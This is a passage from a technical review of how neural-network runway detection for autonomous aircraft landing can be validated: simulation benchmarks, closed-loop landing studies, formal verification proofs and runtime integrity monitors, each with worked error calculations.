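and their ratio is $Z/W$, the distance divided by the runway's width. At 5 km, distance suffers 111 times as much. The reason is that the camera measures sideways position directly, as an angle, but has to infer distance from the small angle between the runway's two edges. The table shows the effect of the same 2-pixel error as the aircraft comes closer.

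| Distance to runway | Runway width in image | Error in distance | Error in sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 m | 18 pixels | 556 m | 5 m |
| 2,000 m | 45 pixels | 89 m | 2 m |
| 1,000 m | 90 pixels | 22 m | 1 m |
| 500 m | 180 pixels | 6 m | 0.5 m |

A real system does somewhat better because it also uses the far end of the runway and combines many frames, but its error is still larger in distance than sideways. In simulated landings, Shoouri and colleagues measured an average error of 4.4 metres in distance and 0.28 metres sideways.

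The distance error also affects vertical guidance. If a barometer gives the correct height but the camera puts the runway 556 metres too far away, an aircraft on a 3-degree path appears to be on a path of about 2.7 degrees. That 0.3-degree error is almost half of full-scale deflection on an ILS glide slope indicator, and the autopilot would respond by flying too high.

Image resolution limits what any benchmark can show about distant runways. LARD 2.0's images are 1,024 pixels across and cover a 60-degree field of view, so a runway 45 metres wide spans less than 7 pixels at 6 km.

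### Landings with the network in the loop

*A hybrid navigation control solution for autonomous approach and landing* (Öman Lundin, Kraïem and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer study on the ONERA platform, carried out with Airbus. A YOLOv11 network found the runway corners, and a Kalman filter combined its output with data from inertial sensors, pressure altitude and distance measuring equipment (DME). With DME, the aircraft calculates its distance from ground stations using their replies to a radio signal. The system did not use satellite guidance. A simulated Boeing 747 flew six landings on the two parallel runways at Toulouse, starting 15 km out, in various weather and light.

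All six ended in a landing. The errors in the two ILS-style deviations, which were the measure of success, stayed below 2 metres sideways and 1 metre vertically.

The network did much worse than the complete system. On an approach to the left-hand runway, it sometimes detected the right-hand one with high confidence, and the filter treated this as a detection of the correct runway. On every approach, the network often failed to identify the correct runway between 15 and 6 km out, and it sometimes detected a runway at another airport or mistook something else for a runway. These errors are clear examples of misleading guidance. The landings succeeded because the other sensors, particularly DME, kept the estimate close to the truth until the camera had a clear view.

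The study is good evidence that fusion with radio ranging can compensate for this kind of error, but it does not support landing with a camera alone. It also included only six landings, all without a failure. Even if these were a fair sample of real operations, they would rule out only failure rates above 39%.

Larger closed-loop tests exist for small drones, where each run is cheap. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025) covers three versions of a drone that looks for a marker on the ground and lands on it while avoiding obstacles, tested in 150 simulated scenarios:

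| Version | Successful landings | Collisions | Poor landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | 71.3% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 42.0% | 48.7% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 3.3% | 12.7% |

The third version was far better overall, but it made three times as many poor landings as the first, partly because more of its flights got far enough to attempt a landing. A drone hovering over a marker has little in common with an airliner in the flare, but the table shows that simulation is best at comparing designs under identical conditions and exposing the next weakness once engineers have removed the last one. It can do both even if the simulated failure rate differs from the real one.

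### From the simulator to the sky

There are several reasons to doubt that a network will fail as rarely in flight as it did in simulation.

A network trained on synthetic images may rely on features of the rendering. If a simulator renders every runway with the same few textures, the network can learn those textures instead of the runway's shape, and then score well in simulation but poorly on images of real runways. LARD 2.0's X-Plane network shows that this happens between one simulator and another.

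Chigot and colleagues tested the step to real images directly. They trained a detector on 1,000 real daytime images, on 10,000 images from X-Plane 12, or on both. They then tested it on 200 real daytime and 200 real night-time images from eight airports that were in none of the training sets. No network trained on a real night image. The scores are average precision on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Training images | Real images, day | Real images, night |
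|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, half day and half night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with a penalty for treating real and synthetic runways differently | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Synthetic images are useful for training. A detector trained only on them did about as well by day as one trained on real images, and its night score was nearly three times as high. The comparison slightly favors synthetic images, because the real set was small and repetitive and the detector had already learned from a large collection of ordinary photographs. Even the best network lost 24 points at night, and measuring that loss required real night images, so a simulator good enough for training a network may not be good enough for testing it.

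Another problem is that a simulator contains only the hazards somebody put into it. Kraïem and colleagues included a sun-facing approach and a snowy one among their tests. Real glare depends on the sun's brightness, but also on reflections inside the lens, dirt on the glass and how the sensor saturates. A plough may leave snow along one edge of a real runway and clear the other. The simulated failure rate leaves out such cases unless a developer has modelled them.

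Cleaning the data can also remove hazards. Bougacha and colleagues discarded images in which the threshold markings were missing or badly degraded, which was sensible because most of these were probably faults in the satellite imagery and would have spoiled the labels. But real runways can also have worn or repainted markings, and a benchmark without them can't test how well a network handles them.

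Benchmark scoring can also hide a hazard. LARD 2.0 accepts as correct any runway whose approach cone contains the aircraft, and two parallel runways can both qualify. The image doesn't show which one the controller has cleared the aircraft to land on. If a network reports the wrong runway at Toulouse, the benchmark could therefore count it as correct, even though the same error misled the filter in the closed-loop study.

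Automated searches make testing less dependent on the scenarios a developer chooses. Adaptive stress testing, for example, uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways for a system to fail in simulation, according to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). According to the review, such searches give no guarantee because they may not cover every scenario. They also can't find failures that the simulator can't produce.

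Zhu and colleagues have tried to measure the realism of simulated images by passing them and real images through a general-purpose vision network and comparing the results. A simulated coastal airport passes if it resembles real coastal airports more than it resembles at least two of the three other types (desert, mountain and urban). This check is useful for catching gross errors, but a scene can look convincingly coastal while its runway edges are a pixel too sharp, and at 5 km the distance estimate depends on a pixel or two. They do not present the measure as a safety threshold, and they say that their simulated data cannot replace validation on real flights.

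### What would make simulated approaches count

Authorities already accept extensive simulation for conventional autoland. Under EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2*, a manufacturer demonstrates touchdown accuracy by analysis, for example in a simulator, and then validates the analysis with flight tests. The simulated landings must cover reasonable combinations of flap setting, centre of gravity, landing weight, wind, turbulence, ILS characteristics and equipment tolerances. EASA notes that flight programmes have typically consisted of 100 landings. These should reach the full steady wind assumed in the simulation, but if that wind doesn't occur during testing, EASA may accept at least four landings in 80% of it, provided that the system is robust near the limit. According to EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), simulation can also support the analysis showing that a fail-operational system is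 extremely unlikely to fail completely below the alert height.

A hundred landings on their own would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, so the simulation provides most of the statistical evidence. Engineers can rely on it because they understand the physics. An aircraft's response to a gust follows known equations, and an ILS beam has a handful of characteristics with published limits. If the simulator matches the aircraft in calm air and in strong wind, engineers have good reason to trust it in winds between the two. A colour image from LARD 2.0 consists of about three million numbers, and no comparable theory predicts which changes to them will cause a network to make errors.

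A developer could still try to validate a visual simulator in the same spirit:

1. Fly real approaches with the camera recording and an independent, accurate measurement of the aircraft's pose.
2. Recreate each approach in the simulator with the same path, time of day and weather. LARD 2.0's generator can already accept recorded flight paths.
3. Run the same network on both sets of images and compare the errors at each runway corner, including how long they last and which frames fail.
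4. Use the simulator to predict the errors at airports and in weather not yet flown, and then fly there to check.

The last step matters most because anyone can adjust a simulator until it reproduces past flights. The result would also apply only to the network tested, since another network might rely on an image detail that the first did not use and the simulator gets wrong.

Even a perfect result would have a limited statistical value. A real approach can fail only if its simulated copy also fails or if the two disagree, so

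$$P_{\text{flight}}\le P_{\text{sim}}+d$$

where $d$ is the probability of a disagreement. If 100 representative pairs show no disagreement, the developer can say with 95% confidence that $d$ is below about 3%. A billion further simulated approaches may bring $P_{\text{sim}}$ close to zero, but they do nothing to reduce $d$. To get the total down to 10⁻⁹, the developer needs either billions of real flights or a convincing reason to believe that the simulator and the world almost never disagree. Conventional autoland has such a reason in its physics, and learned vision so far does not.

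A more modest use of simulation needs no images. The developer records the network's errors on real flights, builds a statistical model of them, and feeds that model into the kind of autoland simulation EASA already accepts, which includes winds, weights and tolerances. Öman Lundin and colleagues did this for the radio part of their system, basing the simulated DME errors on four real flights. For a camera, the method would reliably show how an aircraft responds to errors of the size and duration that the network usually makes. The model would omit rare errors that never occurred on the recorded flights, such as a high-confidence detection of the wrong runway.

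## What mathematical proofs about the network can show

Test flights and simulations can only sample a network's behaviour. Formal verification proves that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set, even if the set is infinite. A proof that covered every image a landing camera could take would make billions of test landings unnecessary. Existing proofs cover far less, mainly because nobody can define the set of all such images.

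A trained network is a fixed calculation $f$. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, takes a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$ and tries to show that

$$x\in X\;\Rightarrow\;f(x)\in Y$$

For a landing network, $X$ might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness step in each colour value, and $Y$ might contain every set of runway corner positions within one pixel of the true positions.

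Testing shows only how a network handled particular images. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tested a network that finds runway signs, using about 150 simulated images and about 50 frames from real taxiing videos. That evidence suits a level D system that reads signs aloud to a pilot. But a colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about $10^{5863}$ versions of the picture. A single proof could cover all of these versions, which are far too many to test.

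A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can also certify every true one. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown".

### An interval through three neurons

Suppose a tiny network estimates how many metres the aircraft is to the right of the centre line from the brightness $x$ of one pixel, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Two neurons each calculate a weighted sum and replace any negative result with zero. A third combines their outputs:

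$$h_1=\max(0,\,10x-3),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,10x-5),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2$$

The developer wants to prove that $y$ stays between 0 and 2.5 whenever $x$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The simplest method passes the interval through one neuron at a time. The first neuron's output lies between 1 and 3. The second neuron's sum lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. This gives a lower bound on $y$ of $1-2\times1=-1$ and an upper bound of $3-2\times0=3$. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the property.

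In fact $y$ never leaves the range from 1 to 2. The bound is loose because it pairs the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$, although no single brightness produces both. Cutting the input interval into pieces removes most of these impossible pairs:

| Brightness $x$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 2 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 2.5 |
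| 0.55 to 0.60 | 2.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 |

All three bounds lie between 0 and 2.5, which proves the property for the infinitely many brightness values in the interval.

Proofs quickly become harder as the network grows. A neuron whose sum could be positive or negative creates two cases, so $n$ such neurons create up to $2^n$ combinations. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifiers that treat these cases exactly give definite answers, but only for small networks. Faster verifiers use approximate bounds and can handle large networks, but are often inconclusive. The best current tools combine the two by splitting the problem wherever the approximate bounds are too loose.

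### Keypoints under small image changes

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023), researchers from Imperial College London, Boeing and Safe Intelligence applied such methods to keypoint detection. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) notes that this work covered only very slight image changes and did not cover the calculation of the aircraft's pose from the keypoints.

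*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) reports the most detailed results. Its network has about 657,000 weights and locates 23 keypoints on an airliner parked at an airport, using images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The pose calculation is the same kind as in landing, although the scene is different. The property to be verified is that the keypoint errors, taken together, stay within limits derived from the allowed error in the pose.

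Considering the keypoint errors together matters because moving all of a runway's corners the same way shifts the estimated position far less than an equal error in the runway's width. A verifier that limits each keypoint's error separately has to make every limit strict enough for the worst combination.

Luo and Liu's verifier first calculates a set that contains every grid of scores the network could produce from the permitted images. An optimisation program then searches this set for scores that would put the keypoints outside the limits. If there are none, the verifier has proved the property. If there are some, it returns "unknown", because the set also contains scores that the network cannot produce.

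The table shows the results when the brightness of the whole image may change by up to 2 levels out of 255. The verifier took a little over a minute per image. For comparison, Luo and Liu also tested 100 random variations of each image.

| Tolerance in angle | Tolerance in position, by axis | Images that passed testing | Images proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 4, 4 and 20 m | 100% | 99% |
| 5° | 2, 2 and 10 m | 100% | 100% |
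| 2° | 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 100% | 64% |
| 1° | 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 89% | 7% |

The percentages leave out images on which the network missed the tolerance before any change. At the strictest tolerance, that was 103 of the 200 images. Of the other 97, 86 passed testing, but the verifier certified only 7. For the 79 that passed testing but were not certified, nobody knows whether the network has a rare failure that the tests missed or the verifier's bounds are too loose. The earlier method, with separate limits for each keypoint, certified about half the images at the loosest tolerance and none at the others.

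A uniform brightness change also produces a very small set of images. If the camera records whole brightness levels, a change of up to 2 levels gives five versions of the picture, and a developer could test all five. Proofs are more useful for larger sets, and Luo and Liu created some by pasting people and vehicles into the scene. The verifier certified 99.5% of cases at the loosest tolerance with one object beside the airliner, and 52% with four versions of the image, each with an object overlapping the airliner. These proofs cover every blend of the original picture and the altered ones. Most of these infinitely many blends are images no camera would take, because they show objects such as a half-transparent truck. They don't include the same truck parked a metre further left.

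### Small movements of the camera

Durand and Gariel, at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation, worked with Safe Intelligence on camera movement, which happens on every approach. A runway is nearly flat, so a formula called a homography gives the position of each of its points in the image after the camera moves. As the camera turns, a single pixel might go from black to white to grey while a painted stripe passes across it. The method encloses the curve of the pixel's brightness against the camera's angle between straight lines, and uses a limit on how fast the brightness can change to prove that the curve doesn't cross them between sampled points. A verifier then checks the network for every movement in the permitted range.

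Durand and colleagues applied this to a network that detects only whether the runway is visible, which is much easier than locating its corners. They certified 16% of test images for camera movements of up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. An airliner at 140 knots travels 10 cm in about 1.4 milliseconds. The network may well be right in many of the uncertified cases, but the proofs cover far less movement than the aircraft makes between one camera frame and the next.

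Computing time is also a problem. On a standard benchmark of handwritten digits, the proof itself took about 8 seconds on average. On traffic-sign networks, the attempt took about an hour and a half, and the verifier certified no images.

### Verifying the camera and the aircraft together

The proofs above each cover a single image, but during a landing, an error on one image can change the flight path and therefore the next image. Reachability analysis calculates every state the aircraft could reach from a set of starting states. For a camera system, this requires a mathematical description of what the camera sees from each position.

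Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, obtained one by simplifying the scene to two straight lines, the edges of a runway 40 metres wide. The camera produces a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels, in which a pixel switches on if a runway edge crosses it. This rule is simple enough to write as a neural network with weights set by hand. Joining it to the learned controller gives a single network that takes the aircraft's position and pitch angle and returns a steering command, so an ordinary verifier can check it. The proof has three steps:

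1. Divide the possible views of the runway into 4,096 small cubes, each covering a narrow range of places where the runway edge can appear in the image.
2. Use the equations of motion to find how much the steering command may vary within a cube before the aircraft could reach an unsafe state.
3. Prove that the joined network's command never varies by more than that in any cube.

The learned controller had two layers of 128 neurons. Step 2 took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each limit tried. Step 3 took an average of 76 seconds per cube, and at that rate all 4,096 cubes would take about three and a half days. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report timings for samples of up to 500 cubes and conclude that the controller is safe.

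"Safe" here means only that the aircraft never enters one unsafe region, 200 metres up with a pitch angle of 57 degrees. This property does not cover touching down near the centre line, although the method can express requirements such as landing before the end of the runway. The analysis in step 2 covered 20 time steps, or two seconds of flight. It allowed the commanded pitch rate to vary by 1.1 radians (63 degrees) per second, which suggests that the property was easy to satisfy. The simulated aircraft also flew at a constant 25 metres per second, always pointed towards the runway, in still air.

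Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that the method ignores wind and image noise and becomes harder as the number of pixels grows. For each runway edge, the camera model needs 68 neurons per pixel, or about 17,000 for their image. It would need about 71 million per edge for the 1,024 × 1,024 images that Bougacha and colleagues use to keep distant runways recognisable.

### Pose estimators with a built-in error bound

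A developer can design and train a network so that it comes with an error bound, instead of checking the network after it is finished. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) does this for flat objects of known shape, including a set of runway markings made up of 19 polygons. A geometric model calculates the exact black-and-white image of the markings from any pose. A network with four convolutional layers (which scan the image for local patterns) and three further layers learns to estimate the pose from the image.

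The proof starts with a test on a regular grid of poses and then limits how much worse the error can be between grid points:

$$\text{error}\le\epsilon+(\eta+\delta)(L_cL_n+1)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error on the grid, $\eta$ is the grid spacing, and $\delta$ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. $L_c$ limits how fast the image can change as the camera moves, and $L_n$ limits how fast the network's output can change as the image changes. The network was trained to keep $L_n$ small.

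For the runway markings, the grid had 5.8 million poses, and the worst position error on it was 1,963 mm. With a spacing of 50 mm, $\delta=0$, $L_c=1$ and $L_n=0.398$, the guaranteed limit is

$$1963+50\times(1\times0.398+1)\approx2033\text{ mm}$$

The corresponding limit on the angle is 31 degrees. These limits are for a model 30 cm long, seen from 1.2 to 4 metres away, so the guaranteed limit on position error can be half the greatest viewing distance. In a test of 10,000 poses, the median errors were much smaller, at 128 mm and 2.5 degrees.

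A finer grid would hardly help, because the network's own worst error accounts for all but 70 mm of the limit. A useful guarantee needs a network with a much smaller worst error. Generating 5.8 million images already takes about two days at the reported speed, and halving the grid spacing would multiply that time by 64 because a pose has six dimensions.

The guaranteed 2-metre bound also depends on two values that Santa Cruz and colleagues chose without proof. They set $\delta$ to zero because no two poses on the grid gave the same image, but poses between grid points can be so close together that their images are identical. They also set $L_c$ to 1 without deriving it. Strictly, no finite value is correct for a black-and-white image, because a pixel can switch when the camera moves by an arbitrarily small amount. A limit on how many pixels can switch between neighbouring grid points might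 repair the argument.

The network returned an estimate for every test pose, whereas the best conventional geometric methods gave a usable answer for 89% to 94% of them. This may not be an advantage for landing, because misleading guidance is usually more dangerous than lost guidance.

### From the modelled scene to a real runway

Each proof about keypoints or camera movement starts from one photograph, so it doesn't show what happens on other photographs. If a verifier certified all 200 of 200 representative photographs, up to 1.5% of new ones could still fail certification under the $3/n$ limit. Proofs based on a geometric scene avoid this problem by covering a continuous range of positions, but the scene contains only what the researchers put into it.

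A bounded brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, so it doesn't reproduce weather such as fog, which hides the far end of a runway more than the near end. Santa Cruz and colleagues extend their guarantee to images with a limited number of wrong pixels, wherever they are, but they state that it doesn't cover a large obstruction or a general change in lighting.

If a network picks the wrong one of two parallel runways, a proof that its answer is stable only shows that it will keep making the same mistake. A proof about the image alone can't show which runway is correct, because that depends on the controller's clearance. The NNLander-VeriF scene has only one runway, so this mistake can't occur there.

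Durand and colleagues did not train their runway network for robustness, and they expect that doing so would help. Luo and Liu attribute much of the gap between test results and what can be proved to loose bounds, which better algorithms could tighten. Their method could also cover fog by using a foggy photograph as one of its altered images and including every blend between clear and foggy, though larger sets have so far been harder to certify. For scenes with other objects, Santa Cruz and colleagues add filters that keep only the part of the image where the markings could be. They tried these on 1,320 frames from a real camera, but the guarantee holds only if few pixels from other objects get through the filters.

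Generative models are meant to make the modelled scene look more like a real one, which none of these replies does much. A developer trains a network to produce a plausible camera image for each aircraft position, then joins that network to the controller and verifies the two together, as NNLander-VeriF does with its hand-built camera. Santa Cruz and colleagues list several examples, including work by Katz and colleagues in 2022 and a 2025 paper by Geng and colleagues on "deterministic world models". The generated images can include textures and shadows that two straight lines leave out, which makes them look more realistic.

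But the proof then applies to the generator's images, and somebody still has to show that a real camera would produce similar ones. Santa Cruz and Shoukry objected to learned camera models because developers had tested them only on samples and could not guarantee that they matched the camera. A proof based on a generator trained on clear days also gives no reason to trust the network in fog.

Another method combines proof with testing. Engineers prove that the aircraft lands safely as long as the error in the position estimated from camera images stays below some limit, and then use flight data to estimate how often it stays below that limit. Proof suits the first step because the equations of flight are much better understood than the appearance of runways. Developers can also use the proof to work out how accurate the network needs to be at each height. But engineers still have to count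 landing approaches to show that the error stays below the limit, and they can't realistically fly enough of them to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion.

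## Runtime checks that could replace an independent guidance source

An instrument landing system (ILS) reveals errors in a camera-based position estimate because it measures the aircraft's position by different means. Without an ILS, the aircraft has to detect those errors by checking the geometry of the estimate, examining the neural network's internal state, or comparing the estimate with other sensors. These checks run on the current image, so they don't require a description of every possible image in advance, as a complete proof would.

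### Predicted errors and calibration

Valentin and colleagues built the best-described check of this kind at Stanford University in 2025, with funding from Airbus. It starts from the standard deviation that their network outputs with each corner coordinate. For one coordinate, the training penalty is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma$$

where $y$ is the true position, $\mu$ is the network's answer and $\sigma$ is its predicted standard deviation. A small $\sigma$ makes any error expensive, while a large one costs something through the logarithm. For an error of a given size, the penalty is lowest when $\sigma$ equals that size, so training pushes $\sigma$ towards the typical error on similar images.

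Predictions are calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as predicted. Of 1,000 coordinates with a $\sigma$ of 1 pixel, about 680 should be within 1 pixel of the truth and about 950 within 2. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but not useful. The predicted errors also have to be small when the image is easy.

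The Stanford researchers trained on 10,093 images from the original LARD collection and tested on 1,261 others. They cropped each image to a small square containing the runway, assuming an earlier step had found it. Their smallest network had a mean error of 0.8 pixels and typically predicted a $\sigma$ of about 1 pixel. It was slightly overconfident, so they suggest enlarging every $\sigma$ by about 20% for safety-critical use. They split the images at random, so the same runways probably appear in both the training and test sets. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) kept each runway in a single set, because images of one runway are so alike that a random split leaks information into the test.

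In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Airbus researchers tried calibration on their own landing data, with differential GPS as the reference. The predicted errors matched the real ones well in the image but less well after conversion to a position, partly because the conversion treats the camera's lens and mounting as perfectly known. In fog at Charlotte, which was unlike the training data, the network failed in several frames and its predicted errors did not consistently grow.

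That failure rules out using $\sigma$ alone as a safety check. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin to each runway box, sized so the box misses the true runway no more often than a chosen rate. But the guarantee assumes that new images resemble the ones used to set the margin, so it would probably fail in the same fog.

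### A consistency test from satellite navigation

A satellite receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether their signals are consistent with one position. In aviation, this check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). According to *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019), RAIM detects a faulty satellite and calculates the largest position error it might fail to detect.

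Valentin and colleagues adapted the detection step by treating runway corners like satellites. The computer finds the pose that best fits the reported corners, calculates where the corners would appear from that pose, and adds up the squared differences in units of predicted error:

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left[\frac{(u_i-\hat u_i)^2}{\sigma_{u,i}^2}+\frac{(v_i-\hat v_i)^2}{\sigma_{v,i}^2}\right]$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the reported coordinates of corner $i$, and $\hat u_i$ and $\hat v_i$ are the recalculated ones. The system rejects the image if $T$ exceeds a threshold.

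The threshold follows from the false-alarm rate that the developer will tolerate. If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, $T$ has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are spare measurements. Four corners leave two. In that case a sound image exceeds a threshold $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$, so one false alarm in 100,000 images requires a threshold of $-2\ln 10^{-5}$, or about 23. (The paper's pseudocode has the comparison backwards, but its text describes the rule correctly.)

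In one of the Stanford examples, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No pose fitted all four corners, and the test rejected the image. The researchers then applied the same error to every validation image. Their plot shows the altered images clearly separated from the unaltered ones, which closely follow the chi-squared curve.

They give no detection or false-alarm rates, and they tried only one type and size of error. They also don't break the result down by distance, which probably matters, because moving the far end of a distant runway by 184 metres may shift its corners by only a pixel or two. The 1,261 images are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, because even with no false alarms they would rule out only rates above about 1 in 420.

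### One displaced corner and four

A simplified example shows which errors the test catches. A camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels is 2 km from a runway 45 metres wide and 3 km long. The near end is 45 pixels wide in the image, and the far end, 5 km away, is 18 pixels wide. Each coordinate has a predicted error of 1 pixel.

Suppose the network places one far corner 9 pixels too far out, so that the far end looks 27 pixels wide. At that width, the far end would be 3,333 metres away and the near end only 333 metres away, but the near end's own width implies a distance of 2,000 metres. The best-fitting pose cannot match both widths and leaves a difference of about 4.5 pixels at each far corner. $T$ is then about 40, well above 23, so the system rejects the image.

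The same 9-pixel error at a near corner passes the check. The near end looks 54 pixels wide, which puts it at 1,667 metres. From there the far end should look 19.3 pixels wide, and the network's estimate is 18. The 1.3-pixel difference is within the expected noise, so the system accepts a distance that is wrong by 333 metres.

If the network locks on to a parallel runway of the same size, level with the correct one and 200 metres to its right, the near corners move by 200 pixels and the far corners by 80. The camera would record the correct runway's corners at the same positions from 200 metres further left, so the corners fit that pose perfectly.

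| Error | Largest corner error | $T$ without noise | Result | Error in position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One far corner too far out | 9 pixels | 40 | Rejected | None used |
| One near corner too far out | 9 pixels | 1 | Accepted | 333 m in distance |
| Whole runway 30 m too far left | 30 pixels | 0 | Accepted | 30 m sideways |
| Parallel runway 200 m to the right | 200 pixels | 0 | Accepted | 200 m sideways |

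Even a parallel runway of a different width can pass the check. If it were 60 metres wide, the system would estimate its distance as about 1,500 metres, its far end would appear about 4 pixels too wide, and $T$ would be about 8.

The algebra explains the blind spot. Let $e$ be the list of corner errors, each divided by its $\sigma$, and let $H$ be the matrix that gives the movement of every corner for a small change in pose. The differences left after fitting are

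$$r=(I-HH^{+})\,e$$

where $H^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $H$. Any error that a change of pose could have produced has the form $e=H\beta$, and for those errors $r$ is zero. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test weakens as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect perfectly correlated ones.

### The largest error the test could miss

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* adds protection levels, the second half of RAIM, to the Stanford pipeline. A protection level is a bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if the test has missed a fault. The aircraft compares this bound with an alert limit, the largest error it can tolerate, and stops using the camera when the bound exceeds the limit.

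To calculate it, the computer considers a fault in each corner in turn. It finds the direction of error that shifts the pose most relative to its effect on $T$. It then finds the largest error in that direction that the test could plausibly miss, adds a margin for ordinary noise, and keeps the worst result across all corners.

For a runway 50 metres wide and 3 km long, with errors of 1 pixel, the bound on distance error was over 400 metres at a range of 1 km and over 700 metres at 2 km. The bounds on sideways and height errors were between 24 and 52 metres. Half the runway's width is 25 metres, so the camera would be unavailable for most of a precise approach.

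Better inputs tighten the bounds considerably. If inertial sensors supply the aircraft's orientation, the computer has only three unknowns to find, and the bounds at 2 km fall to below 140 metres in distance, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres in height. Using 30 points along the runway edges instead of four corners cuts the distance bound at 1 km from over 400 metres to under 26.

With four corners and an unknown orientation, the method can cover only one faulty corner at a time. Its bounds also assume that each corner fails independently, with a probability of 10⁻⁴. This assumption comes from satellites, where decades of monitoring support such figures. Nobody has measured them for neural networks, so the 10⁻⁴ is a placeholder. Under that assumption, all four corners would fail together in one image out of 10¹⁶. Yet within six simulated flights approaching Toulouse, the network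 sometimes chose the wrong runway, which puts all four corners in the wrong place.

Satellites are separate machines with their own clocks, but a single network produces all the runway corners from one image, so one error can shift every corner. Adding points along the runway edges doesn't solve this, because a network that mistakes a parallel runway for the correct one places all 30 points on the wrong runway.

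### Monitoring the network's internal features

In its guidance, EASA asks developers to monitor a model's internal representation of the situation as well as its input and output. In a 2026 follow-up, Valentin and colleagues tried to do this for a landing network trained on LARD 2.0, to check whether the network's output depends on the runway or on incidental features of the image.

The network divides the image into 256 patches and represents each by a list of 384 numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything recognisable. The researchers therefore used dictionary learning, which searches for a set of directions $d_j$ such that each list $z$ is close to a sum of only a few:

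$$z\approx x_1d_1+x_2d_2+\dots+x_{512}d_{512}$$

Each patch could have at most eight nonzero coefficients $x_j$. The 512 directions, or features, reproduced over 90% of the variation in the lists.

The researchers then divided the features into content and style by comparing how often each was active across four of LARD 2.0's image sources, which show the same kind of scene in different renderings. A feature active equally often in all four probably responds to the runway, while one active mainly in a single source probably responds to that source's colours or textures. They labelled the half of the features that varied least across sources as content and the other half as style. Sample patches supported the split, as content features responded to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon.

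The last layer of the network, which calculates the corner positions, put about 82% of its weight on content features. That sounds reassuring, but a second network put about 80% of its weight there and was much less accurate:

| Network | Weight on content | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ordinary images | 82% | 1.9 pixels | 4.4 pixels |
| Trained from scratch | 80% | 3.2 pixels | 7.4 pixels |

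The two content scores are statistically indistinguishable, so they don't explain the accuracy gap. The calculation may also inflate the scores, because it gives more weight to frequently active features. Those features are likely to have steadier rates, which is the basis for labelling a feature as content. If all four sources share some artefact, such as clear skies, features that respond to it will also count as content.

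The better network's mean error is more than twice its median because a minority of images have large errors, and a monitor needs to find those images. The out-of-model-scope monitor accepts an image only if enough of the expected features are active. It needed only 34 of the 512 features, 78% of which were content features, and reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that given one acceptable and one unacceptable image, it ranks them correctly 96% of the time.

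The unacceptable images were crops that contained none of the four runway corners. The monitor therefore learned to recognise whether the corners were in the picture, which is much easier than detecting that the network has misplaced one by ten pixels. A parallel runway also has clear edges and markings, so the monitor would probably accept it in place of the correct one. The test does not cover this error, because in the images from airports with parallel runways (about 64% of the total), the researchers painted a small coloured square to show the network whether to locate the left, right or centre runway.

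### Missed errors and needless go-arounds

A monitor can catch every error by rejecting every image, so its detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Dario and colleagues measured both for three simple monitors. Their network made mistakes on 20% of 2,212 synthetic images, under a fairly strict standard for runway boxes. One monitor checked that the aircraft was inside the expected approach cone, using the aircraft's known position and orientation. Another compared the brightness, colour saturation and texture of each image with the training images. A third compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections.

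| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach cone | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Rejecting 20% of images at random would catch about 20% of the errors, so the first two monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors. Rejecting an image from outside the cone is still correct, even if the network's output for that image was right. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

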